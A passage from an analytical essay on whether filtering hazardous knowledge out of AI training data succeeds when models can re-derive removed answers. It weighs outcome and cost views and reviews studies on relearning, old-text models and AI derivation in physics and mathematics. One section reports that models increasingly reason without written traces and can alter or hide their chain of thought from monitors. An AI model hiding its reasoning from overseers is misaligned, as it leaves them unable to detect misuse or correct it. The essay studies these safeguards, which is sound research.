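O'Brien also proposed a way around the conflict between safety and science. A developer would train a model on filtered data and give it to most users. The developer would then continue training a copy on the material the filter had removed, and offer that copy only to people who had registered in advance, such as biologists. He guessed that the filtered model would be enough for more than 99% of users.

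Anthropic later divided access in a similar way, but both of its versions have the same knowledge. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are forms of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Under O'Brien's proposal, the general version would never have learned the material, which would matter if someone stole the parameters or got past the safeguards.

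Other participants complained that much of Wei's case was prediction. He wrote that Anthropic *expected* models' use of tools to make the problem worse, and that further progress would *likely* have required very broad removal. One of them pointed out that Chen and colleagues had given a favourable account of filtering only months earlier, and suspected the company had switched to a cheaper method instead of finding that filtering didn't work. Someone else answered that a good argument is evidence too, even before anyone runs the experiment. That is true, and Wei's prediction about tools was sensible. But his claim about how much science a sufficient filter would remove needs measurement, and he gave no figures.

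### What Anthropic's documents show about Claude Opus 4

More specifically, one participant in the discussion claimed that Anthropic had filtered some weapons-related text out of the training data for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to keep the model below the threshold at which company policy requires stronger safeguards. According to this participant, the model still was not clearly below that threshold.

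Anthropic's documents confirm only the last part. The policy requires AI Safety Level 3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them. In its *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached this level. The card mentions only general methods of cleaning and filtering training data, including deduplication and classification, and its description of the weapons-related tests names no training-data filter.

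Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the measures the company relied on to prevent misuse. They include classifiers that screen questions and answers, later monitoring of conversations, and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, but not a filter on training data. Anthropic's shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, describes much the same measures and presents them as a precaution taken before the company knew whether the model needed them.

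None of this refutes the claim. "Classification" could cover a weapons-related filter, and a company might well leave a filter off a list of safeguards if it hadn't worked as intended. But Opus 4 is not a known case of a failed filter.

The same system card shows how a developer can test outcomes directly. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and outside specialists graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had considered anything up to 2.8 times acceptable, but judged the result too close to that limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. Participants could use the model's research tools, so the scores did not distinguish between help the model remembered, derived or looked up.

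In another set of tests, how the model reached its answer did matter to Anthropic. The company had designed some computational biology tasks to measure whether models could analyse unfamiliar problems in several steps. It then found that models could score very highly on some of them by searching the literature or remembering published results, and concluded that such scores did not reflect the ability it was worried about. A model that derives an answer can probably derive others that nobody has tested, but a model may remember one answer without knowing any others like it. So even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to ask how the model reached its answer.

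The classifiers that Wei preferred also have a weakness, because they protect only the conversations they screen. If a training-data filter keeps knowledge out of a model, that knowledge is missing in every conversation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers (the "filters" in the title) did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

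### O'Brien's change of emphasis

By autumn 2026, O'Brien himself had become less satisfied with filtering. He wrote that filtering is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because people can fine-tune a model on the relevant material or put that material in the prompt.

His own experiments in 2025 had already shown both points, and none of the defences his team tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. But he had since changed his mind about how much this matters. In 2025, he and his colleagues had argued that a person who can find a hazardous text gets little extra help from a model that reads it. By 2026, he thought he had been judging by the chatbots of the time. He wrote that he knows how to program, yet he gets enormous help from a group of Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock.

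In the earlier argument, the model was only a source of information. An agent that can plan the work, carry out parts of it and correct its own mistakes is useful even to someone who has read every relevant paper. That is a good reason to worry more about what a model can do with a text than about whether it remembers the text.

O'Brien now thinks a lasting solution would stop open-weight models both from learning the target knowledge and from reasoning about it when a user supplies it. He expects strict filtering to work for a while but to stop working as models improve, and he thinks the better methods still need basic research. He worries that companies are treating filtering as a complete solution, and mentioned Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a possible example. One reader doubted that this was widespread, because they had seen open-weight developers publish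 little about filtering.

In his 2026 reassessment, he still holds that filtering prevents models from learning the target material, and calls that a success. He regrets emphasising that success over the question of whether the resulting model is safe to release. This can be mistaken for the outcome view, but he does not say that the filters failed.

### Nuclear secrecy

United States law on nuclear weapons is the closest human precedent for the outcome view. Most government secrets are secret because an official classified them, and officials can classify only information that the government produces, owns or controls. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, along with certain data about nuclear materials, unless the government has removed it from the category. Unlike copyright law, the Act makes no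 exception for people who worked something out on their own, because its purpose is to prevent harm from the information itself. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it.

The government tried to enforce the rule against a magazine in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist with no access to classified documents, had written an article for *The Progressive* about how hydrogen bombs work, drawing on public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The magazine argued that he had used only what a diligent person could find. The government replied that the law applied regardless of his sources, and that some of the information in the article was not public. A federal judge in Wisconsin stopped publication with a preliminary injunction in March. In September, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information,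 and the government abandoned the case. *The Progressive* published the article that November. No appeals court decided whether the government may stop people from publishing such a secret if they worked it out themselves.

Officials already had reason to expect that people could. In 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to learn whether a country without nuclear weapons could design one without access to secrets. It hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had no special knowledge of weapons, and allowed them only unclassified sources. They worked only on paper. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the test and the laboratory sent back a result. By 1967, two of them had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible.

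The experiment supports the claim that people can work out a removed answer again, but it took trained physicists more than two years, and they had help that ordinary published sources would not have given them. They knew from the start that it could be done, and the laboratory gave them test results whenever reasoning was not enough. An auditor who tells a filtered model which of its attempts are on the right track gives it similar help on a smaller scale, and would be wrong to report that the model derived the answer unaided.

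Nuclear law's outcome rule also governs what people may disclose, which is a different question from whether a filter worked. If an outsider works out a secret independently, that doesn't mean the guards and safes at a weapons laboratory failed. The corresponding rule for a language model would be that it shouldn't give a user the hazardous answer, even if it derived that answer itself. This rule is sensible, but refusals and screening classifiers enforce it, rather than training-data filters.

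### What the view asks of a filter

If the outcome view is right, every filter fails once models reason well enough, at least for answers that reasoning alone can reach. Suppose two developers each try to filter the string-search algorithm out of the training data for a very capable model. One filter lets thousands of copies through and the other lets none through, but both models produce the algorithm, so both filters failed under the outcome view.

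People who hold the view can accept this consequence. A safeguard may do exactly what its designers intended and still be too weak for its purpose, and a developer needs to know that it no longer protects anyone. They are right that this is a reason to stop relying on the filter, but it doesn't show that the filter is faulty. A developer who confuses the two may spend months searching the training data for a leak that doesn't exist.

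Judging a filter this way also makes it responsible for outcomes that other safeguards should prevent. One participant in the 2026 discussion imagined a perfect filter, which leaves no trace of the dangerous knowledge in the parameters and removes no useful knowledge. A model with web search could still find the material and reason about it. The developer would need to prevent that by training the model not to do so or by monitoring it, and would then no longer need the filter.

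The first half of this argument is sound, but the conclusion follows only if the other methods are close to perfect. Suppose screening misses one hazardous request in a hundred, and the filtered model, without search, can answer only one in five of the requests that get through. If the two are independent, a user gets an answer to one hazardous request in five hundred instead of one in a hundred. On a strict outcome view, both safeguards failed, yet removing the filter would make the model five times as likely to give a hazardous answer. The filter matters more for an open-weight model, which has no screening.

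"Gives the answer at all" is also an imprecise standard, because the result depends on how much of the answer the user supplies. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested on string search failed without hints but often succeeded with a step-by-step description. The number of attempts matters too, because a model that picks randomly among four options will be right a quarter of the time.

An auditor who uses the outcome view therefore has to decide before testing which tools the model may use, what the prompt may contain, how many attempts count, and what success rate is too high. Setting that rate requires a comparison, either with a matched model or with what people can do without any model, as in Anthropic's trial. Auditors who compare success rates this way are measuring how much the filter reduced the model's help, which is close to the difficulty view.

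## Third view: the filter worked to the degree that it made the answer costlier

A model that prints the string-search algorithm from a leaked copy is more useful to someone who wants it than one that needs long reasoning and several wrong attempts. On the outcome view, both models' filters have failed, because both models end up producing the algorithm. People who hold the difficulty view credit the second model's filter for the extra trouble. Since that trouble is mostly money, time and mistakes, "cost view" is a more exact name for their position.

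Proponents of this view regard recall and derivation as two ways to get the same answer, with derivation taking more effort. A filter that blocks recall leaves users with derivation, and the extra effort measures how well the filter worked. On this view success is a matter of degree, so a developer can rank two imperfect filters, or ask whether a stricter one is worth the harmless text it would remove.

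Other kinds of protection work this way. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes by how many minutes they withstand attack. A safe with a TL-30 rating has to withstand 30 minutes of work by testers with common tools. The owner knows that a burglar with enough time will get in, but buys the safe because the guards need less than half an hour to arrive. A filter can also delay people who want the answer, and it may make some give up and lead others to act on a wrong answer, even if the right one is still possible to get.

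### Putting a number on the cost

Suppose one attempt at an answer costs *a*, counting both the computing charge and the user's time, and succeeds with probability *p*. If attempts are independent, a user needs 1/*p* of them on average. Adding the total cost of checking, *v*, gives the expected cost of a correct answer:

$$E = \frac{a}{p} + v$$

The filter's effect is the ratio between this cost for the filtered model and for the matched model:

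$$R = \frac{E_{\text{filtered}}}{E_{\text{matched}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the filter made no difference to this answer.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The matched model recalls the string-search algorithm and usually gets it right. The filtered model has to derive it, which takes longer and usually fails. The user tests each program against the slow, obvious search on random texts, at 10 cents a test.

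| | Matched model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $0.80 | $2.90 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 90% | 20% |
| Average number of attempts | 1.1 | 5 |
| Cost of all attempts | $0.89 | $14.50 |
| Cost of all checks | $0.11 | $0.50 |
| Expected cost of a correct answer | $1.00 | $15.00 |

The filter made the answer 15 times as expensive, but this added only $14, which would hardly stop anyone who wanted the algorithm.

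The formula also holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose a model always gets one question in five right and always gets the other four wrong. Its success rate is 20%, as in the table, but asking again never helps. An auditor can distinguish this case from independent attempts only by repeating each question.

### Answers that are hard to check

String search is an easy case because a computer can test the program in seconds. The apple-storage trial is harder because a grower who asks a filtered model which variety keeps longest can check the answer only by storing apples over a winter, which amounts to repeating the trial. Checking could then take far more work than all the model's attempts together.

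A grower who can't afford that has to act on an answer that may be wrong. Suppose that storing the right variety earns $1,000 and storing the wrong one loses $600. If the matched model recalls the trial and is right 90% of the time, its answer is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $600 = $840 on average. If the filtered model infers an answer from related measurements and is right 40% of the time, its answer is worth 0.4 × $1,000 − 0.6 × $600 = $40. Both models might name the same variety, but the grower has much less reason to rely on the filtered model's answer.

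The discount comes from unreliability, so a derived answer that was right 90% of the time would be worth just as much as the recalled one. Derived answers tend to be less reliable because every step is a chance to go wrong. If each of *n* steps is right with probability *r*, independently of the others, the whole derivation succeeds with probability

$$p = r^n$$

| Steps | Each step 90% reliable | Each step 99% reliable |
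|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |

The number of steps a model needs to reach the answer gives a rough scale from recall to derivation. Verbatim recall takes close to a single step, and working from recalled premises adds perhaps one or two. Working the algorithm out from general principles may take dozens. A filter that removes an answer but leaves its immediate premises therefore adds few steps, even if it removed everything it targeted.

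Mistakes in real derivations are often easier to recover from than the table implies. A model may detect its own mistakes, and a user who can check each step has to repeat only the ones that failed. With ten steps at 90% reliability, that takes about 11 steps on average. A user who can check only the final result, and starts again whenever it is wrong, needs about 29. The filter therefore adds less work for an expert than for a beginner, even when both use the same model.

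### What researchers have measured

Published estimates of how much harder a filter makes it to get the answer vary widely because they measure different things. Some are factors in the thousands, while others are sums of money as low as a few hundred dollars or less.

Rathi and Radford measured how much a filter slows learning during pretraining. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tested how well each predicted medical papers. For each filtered model, they estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict the papers equally well. When they removed individual medical tokens, the largest filtered model predicted the papers only as well as an unfiltered model would with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30.

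The 7,000 figure seems to rest partly on extrapolation. The researchers increased the training text in proportion to model size, so their smallest model used roughly 1/870 of the largest one's computation. An unfiltered model that used 1/7,000 of the largest one's computation would have been smaller than any they trained.

The 7,000-fold increase doesn't apply to users who ask medical questions, either. The team's test on common consumer health questions is a closer guide to what users would experience. On that test, the token-filtered models' correctness scores were a tenth or less of the unfiltered model's. This doesn't simply mean that users would need ten times as many attempts. Some answers were circular, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, so many of the failures probably came from a lack of knowledge, which asking again wouldn't fix.

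The low figures come from studies of how much it takes to restore the removed ability. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Several of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

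As with Rathi and Radford's medical filters, the effect grew with model size. One test measured how well the models' predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins, the filter's target, rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both.

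However, further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The computing cost rose steeply with model size, from little more than $1 for a model of 150 million parameters to about $14 for one of 650 million and $47 to $79 for the largest, all at the same rates. These figures don't cover finding suitable data, which is mostly public in this field, or the skill to use it. The exact amounts are uncertain because the team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

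Maiwald and colleagues similarly estimated that it would cost less than $100 to reverse the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' language models. Those models had withstood far more fine-tuning than models with other safeguards, but ten thousand steps of fine-tuning came to only about ten hours on one expensive chip.

Glarou and Jaggi tried to make filtered material harder to relearn. Their method, DETER, filters medical documents out of the training text, then uses some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, DETER takes one step in the opposite direction, which makes the model worse at predicting the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each finished model had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

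At 1.03 billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed about 100,000 tokens, while the DETER model needed 2.09 million, just over 20 times as many. At 113 million parameters, the difference was only threefold. General ability declined little, though biology declined somewhat more.

The 20-fold figure compares DETER with filtering, so it doesn't measure what filtering achieves. It is also a multiple of a small number, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of what the model was pretrained on. The figure also depends on the test. On medical questions, the DETER model stayed behind the filtered one throughout fine-tuning, but by the end it was no worse than a model with token filtering.

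The estimated advantage of token filtering over removing whole documents depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Rathi and Radford found token filtering more than 200 times as effective when they measured computation, but their figures imply an advantage of about nine times when they counted the medical text needed for relearning. Glarou and Jaggi, with smaller models and different filter settings, found an advantage of about two times. An auditor's report that a filter made the answer 200 times harder to get is therefore almost uninformative unless it also states how difficulty was measured and what the filter was compared with.

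None of these figures measures how much work it takes to derive the answer. The pretraining figure compares how fast models learn, and the relearning figures measure what it takes to teach the removed material again. The closest result is from a side experiment in the protein study, where the team trained the largest filtered model further on permitted proteins only. This closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one stayed behind. The filtered model could evidently recover some of the removed ability from permitted data, but it did so through more training rather than reasoning.

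To measure derivation directly, someone would have to ask a filtered model and its matched model the same questions, without supplying any of the removed material, and count all the resources each used to reach a correct, checked answer. The string-search experiment by Zhao and colleagues came close, although it used unlearning instead of a filter. Without hints, their models failed in all 128 attempts. The true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, in which case a user would need about 43 attempts on average, compared with about one before the unlearning. The result therefore suggests that unlearning multiplied the number of attempts needed by at least about 40, provided it did not also make the models reluctant to derive the answer, but it can't show that they would never succeed.

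### Whether derivation is easier to see

An attempt takes money and time, and for someone with bad intentions it also carries the risk of being noticed. Today's strongest models usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can have another model read it. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering helps with detection even if a capable model can work around the filter. A model that has to reason at length about a removed subject gives a screening classifier much more text to examine than a model that remembers the answer.

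In the formula, a monitor lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose it stops half of all attempts at a recalled answer and 95% of attempts at a derived one, because the reasoning makes those easier to detect. In the string-search example, the filter's cost ratio would rise from 15 to about 150. A developer that suspends accounts after a warning would raise the ratio further, since a user who needs many attempts has many chances to be caught.

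This works only if models write their reasoning down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that they might not always do so legibly, for example because it expected more training by trial and error to pull written reasoning away from ordinary human language. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported on AISI's pre-release tests of new models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

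The most relevant test used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. A model may therefore now be able to complete a derivation that would take such a student 40 minutes without leaving a written trace.

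Models have also become better at controlling what they do write. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reported on tests in which OpenAI asked its models to alter their written reasoning in particular ways. For reasoning of around 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra is better still at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, according to an OpenAI safety document quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These results matter for misuse because a user could give such instructions as easily as a tester.

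The trend may be hard to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, so it tends to arrive with other improvements to the model. The Russian business magazine Инк, reporting on OpenAI's research, adds a financial reason. A small model that writes long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but the long reasoning takes more computation. OpenAI has also redesigned its models so that they can think for longer before writing each token. *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, in Understanding AI, suggests that this may make their reasoning less transparent.

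But the visibility argument still holds for long derivations. AISI found that models had trouble keeping a subject out of their reasoning when that reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, and it considers monitoring useful for tasks that require long reasoning. According to Инк, the OpenAI researchers also found that in some tests the models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at getting past monitors.

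So the argument holds best when a model has to work through a long derivation, like Knuth's afternoon at the blackboard. It is weakest when the model recalls the premises, because it can easily make one short inference from them without writing it out. The boundary between these cases is moving towards longer derivations. On AISI's measure, it moved from 6 minutes to 40 with one model. The argument fails altogether for open-weight models, because people can run them unmonitored.

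### A price that falls

A measured cost applies only to one model at one time. Cryptographers have seen the cost of breaking a cipher fall. In 1977 the United States government published the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher with about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Trying them all was then too expensive for almost everyone. Computing became cheaper, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

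Better reasoning could reduce a filter's cost ratio even faster. A 50-step derivation takes about 194 attempts on average if each step is 90% reliable, but fewer than two if each step is 99% reliable. In the string-search example, suppose the next filtered model derives the algorithm in 80% of attempts, at 90 cents each. Including checking, a correct answer costs $1.25. If the matched model's answer still costs $1.00, the ratio has fallen from 15 to 1.25 with the same filter.

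Someone who holds this view can accept all of that. Safes also become easier to open as tools improve, and people replace them. A filter that delays a dangerous use by two years is valuable if developers and governments use that time to prepare. A model that is already public doesn't get better at reasoning by itself, so the effort needed to get the answer from it falls slowly. The next model is the larger danger, and its developer can test it before releasing it.

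Relearning may follow a different trend. In the protein study, it took more computation as models grew. In the DETER study, larger filtered models needed slightly less medical text, but each token took more computation to train on, so the total computation still rose about sevenfold. As models grow, a filter might therefore become harder to reverse by training and easier to get around by reasoning, and a single trend line for the difficulty of getting the answer would hide that difference.

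### The cheapest route

People who want an answer look for the cheapest way to get it, so they don't pay the average price. If it costs $15 to have the filtered model derive the string-search algorithm but a library trip costs $3, the answer costs $3, and the filter has at most tripled the price.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use removed information when it was in the prompt. Rathi and Radford worry that capable models may even learn a removed skill from a few examples that a search tool finds. When the removed material is easy to find, few people would bother to have the model derive the answer, so the difficulty of deriving it is little evidence of safety.

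An average over questions can mislead in the same way. Suppose a filter makes 99 answers take a hundred times as much computation to recover and has no effect on one other. The average ratio is about 99, but someone who needs only the unprotected answer needs no extra computation. The computation required does vary in practice. In the 650-million-parameter protein model, the hardest group of viral proteins to relearn took at least seven times as much computation as the easiest groups, which had already caught up when the team first checked.

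The effort needed to get an answer can also drop sharply after someone first succeeds. If one expert spends a month deriving a removed answer and posts it online, everyone else can find it by searching. The filter's effect then depends on the most capable person who is willing to publish, and an average over users would miss that person.

Auditors can meet these objections to the third view by recording how much effort the easiest known method takes for each answer, instead of an average. But they can only measure methods that somebody has thought of, so the true minimum may be lower than the one they record. It can't be higher unless they have made a mistake.

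## How far models get from permitted knowledge alone

The three views on filter failure differ mainly over a model that was trained on clean text and works out the string-search algorithm itself. They largely agree about a filtered model that recalls the algorithm from a leaked file, and about one that can't produce it at all.

The dispute matters more the more often models derive removed answers. If they almost never do, an auditor who gets a removed answer out of a filtered model can assume a leak, and everyone will agree that the filter failed. If models derive such answers often and easily, getting one is weak evidence of a leak, and people who agree on every fact about the model will still disagree about whether the filter failed.

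### Models trained only on old text

The cleanest test of derivation is to train a model only on text older than a discovery, because the model then can't recall it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a demanding version in February 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein reached in 1915. No model has passed this test, which is now known as the Einstein test.

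In 2026, Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model, on text from before 1900. He then gave it the results of landmark physics experiments and asked it to explain them. Some of its answers contained parts of later theories, such as the idea that light comes in definite amounts of energy or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. It did not work out quantum mechanics or relativity, and Hla considered it too small for real reasoning. Isolated statements like those about light and gravity are also weak evidence of derivation. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, so the pre-1900 text already contained something close to the idea about light.

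Talkie, which Nick Levine and colleagues released in April 2026, is about four times as large. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. Its developers tested it on Python, a programming language that appeared 60 years after that cutoff, by putting a few example programs in the prompt and asking for new ones. Talkie solved a small share of the tasks, mostly with one-line programs or slight changes to the examples. In one case they showed it a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. This required a real but very short inference, and the prompt supplied almost all the premises.

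Nobody seems to have built a much larger model of this kind since. *Time Machine Experiments*, a September 2026 proposal for using such models to study people, still described Talkie as one of the largest.

These models are weak at tasks much easier than physics. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them, including the paper's own TypewriterLM, on ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 25%.

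| Model | Parameters | Training text | ARC, easier questions | ARC, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | up to 1900 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1700 to 1913 | 43.3 | 27.9 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | up to 1930 | 55.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | modern | 77.4 | 51.6 |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder school questions, so its failure to derive relativity is unsurprising. Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of Talkie's size, easily beat Talkie. Some of the gap comes from questions about things that people in 1930 had never heard of, but much of it probably comes from having less training text. TypewriterLM's developers found only 54 billion tokens and trained on them about two and a half times, whereas current models train on trillions.

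The old-text models also miss most of the later training that teaches modern models to reason at length. That training uses modern problems and feedback from modern models, which would bring in knowledge from after the cutoff date. Luo and colleagues avoided this by allowing only answers made of words from an old source passage, plus some common function words, and they deliberately kept this stage light. A strong modern model is not an easy substitute, because, as *Time Machine Experiments* notes, telling it to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove what it knows.

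The task is also harder than the one a filtered model faces. Text from 1911 contains no trace of general relativity. If a developer in 2026 filtered out every explanation of the theory, the remaining text might still mention that the clocks on navigation satellites need correcting for gravity, or that telescopes see distant galaxies distorted into arcs. A model can reason backwards from these consequences to the theory. So even ignoring the difference in size, the failures of models trained on old text are no reassurance that a large filtered model would fail too.

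### What the strongest models derive

The best measurements of strong models come from new problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research calculations in theoretical physics whose answers nobody had published. Specialists took some from their own notes and made others by changing a calculation in one of their papers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One problem involves a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole. An earlier paper had done the calculation in five dimensions, and the solver has to adapt the equations to four and solve them numerically.

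GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right with web search and 46 without it, where each problem cost about $1.90. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right with or without search. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the better of the two open-weight models with search, got 27 right with it and 25 without. In several cases the experts first marked Astra's answer wrong, then found the error in their own solutions.

Most of these answers fall in the middle of the range from recall to derivation. The strongest models did not need search because they had memorised much of the physics literature, including its formulas. They recalled a published method and adapted it. Weaker models sometimes recalled a method without adapting it. With search on, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied the published five-dimensional formulas to the black-string problem unchanged, which gives a wrong answer in four dimensions.

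If a filter had removed only the final result of such a calculation, a user could have recovered it for about two dollars. If the filter had also removed the paper describing the method, the model would have had to work out much more, and this experiment doesn't show how well it would have done. Chandra and colleagues also can't rule out leaks, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

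Older tests made models look worse at physics than they were. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-graded six widely used tests. Of 250 answers that had counted as wrong, only 12 contained physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* The rest had been marked wrong because of ambiguous questions, faulty reference answers or bad grading. An auditor should check the answer key before concluding from a low score that a model can't derive something.

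Mathematics provides stronger evidence, because models have now proved things that nobody had proved before. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by showing that solutions to the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have also settled the "dying percolation conjecture", an important open problem about how random links in a grid join up. A model can't recall a proof that no one has written down, although it does recall many of the theorems and techniques that go into one.

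However, a problem that people call unsolved may already have a published solution, so a model that answers it hasn't necessarily derived the answer. In autumn 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. heise online's *Creative solution* reports that mathematicians soon pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Rumours about the proof's origins also circulated among mathematicians before the Navier-Stokes announcement, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI denied all the rumours.

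Mathematicians differ over how original the ideas in these proofs are. When an AI system disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, the number theorist Arul Shankar saw original, ingenious ideas. The Decoder reported that Thomas Bloom was more reserved, saying the proof brought nothing fundamentally new on the geometric side. The proof used sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory, so a large part of the achievement was recognizing that they applied. Other cases look more original. In August 2026 James Maynard, who studies prime numbers at Oxford, told Scientific American that a problem about how the primes are distributed had needed a real new idea, and that a result by Claude seemed to supply one.

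The difference hardly matters for a filter. Applying a known tool in a new field is an analogy, and a model that knows the Aho-Corasick method needs only a good analogy to reach the string search that a developer removed from the training data.

A model can even derive an answer that contradicts its training text. In early 2026 GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula for a quantity that describes one kind of interaction between gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. Physicists had long assumed this quantity was zero at the simplest level of calculation, so recall would have given zero. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) reports that it is not zero under certain conditions, and that another OpenAI model proved the formula.

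In each of these successes, someone had posed a precise question. In *PHYRD* (2026), a test based on published theoretical physics, models often completed individual derivations but missed some other requirement of the research problem. Chandra and colleagues know of no breakthrough in theoretical physics that an AI agent has led. They find that agents are poor at choosing interesting problems, or at switching to a related problem when the original one is too hard. This is a serious limitation for science but a smaller one for misuse, because a person who wants an answer the filter removed already knows what to ask for.

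Strong models derive a great deal when the premises are in their parameters, and weak models derive very little when many premises are missing. Nobody has published a test of the case that matters most for filtering, which is a model as strong as Astra whose training text lacked both the answer and closely related material.

### Inference from scattered hints

A model may also make inferences during training, combining facts from many documents into a conclusion that none of them contains. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning.

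In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed that models can infer a fact that their training data never states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on distances between known cities and an unknown one, identified only by a number. Afterwards the models could often say that the unknown city was Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning and with none of the distances in the prompt. In other experiments, a model trained on single coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and a model trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function that connected them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, especially with complicated structures.

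A filter that reads one document at a time would have let all those distances through. But the models had already learned about Paris from their original training text, and fine-tuning taught them only that a new label referred to it. If a developer had removed Paris from that text, the distances would have pointed to a place the models had learned nothing about. The functions are a better analogy for a removed algorithm, because a model can build a function from arithmetic it has already learned, but the functions the models recovered were simple.

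Later work has the same limitation. In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical details that matched Hitler, none of which identified him on its own. The model began to answer as Hitler. It had connected scattered facts that no filter would have flagged, but it had already learned about Hitler before the fine-tuning.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that a filter has approved. It also reports that filters seem to give lasting protection when they remove an entire scientific or engineering field, but not when they remove a niche scientific topic. This pattern would be expected if models rebuild a narrow topic from the field around it. But niche topics are also harder to recognise,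 so material the filter missed could produce the same pattern.

### Discovery and the neighbouring data

A stricter experiment tests whether a model can produce answers it has never stored under any name. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models, of 12 and 20 billion parameters, on materials from a November 2024 snapshot of a public database. They then gave the models descriptions of materials added later and asked for the chemical formulas.

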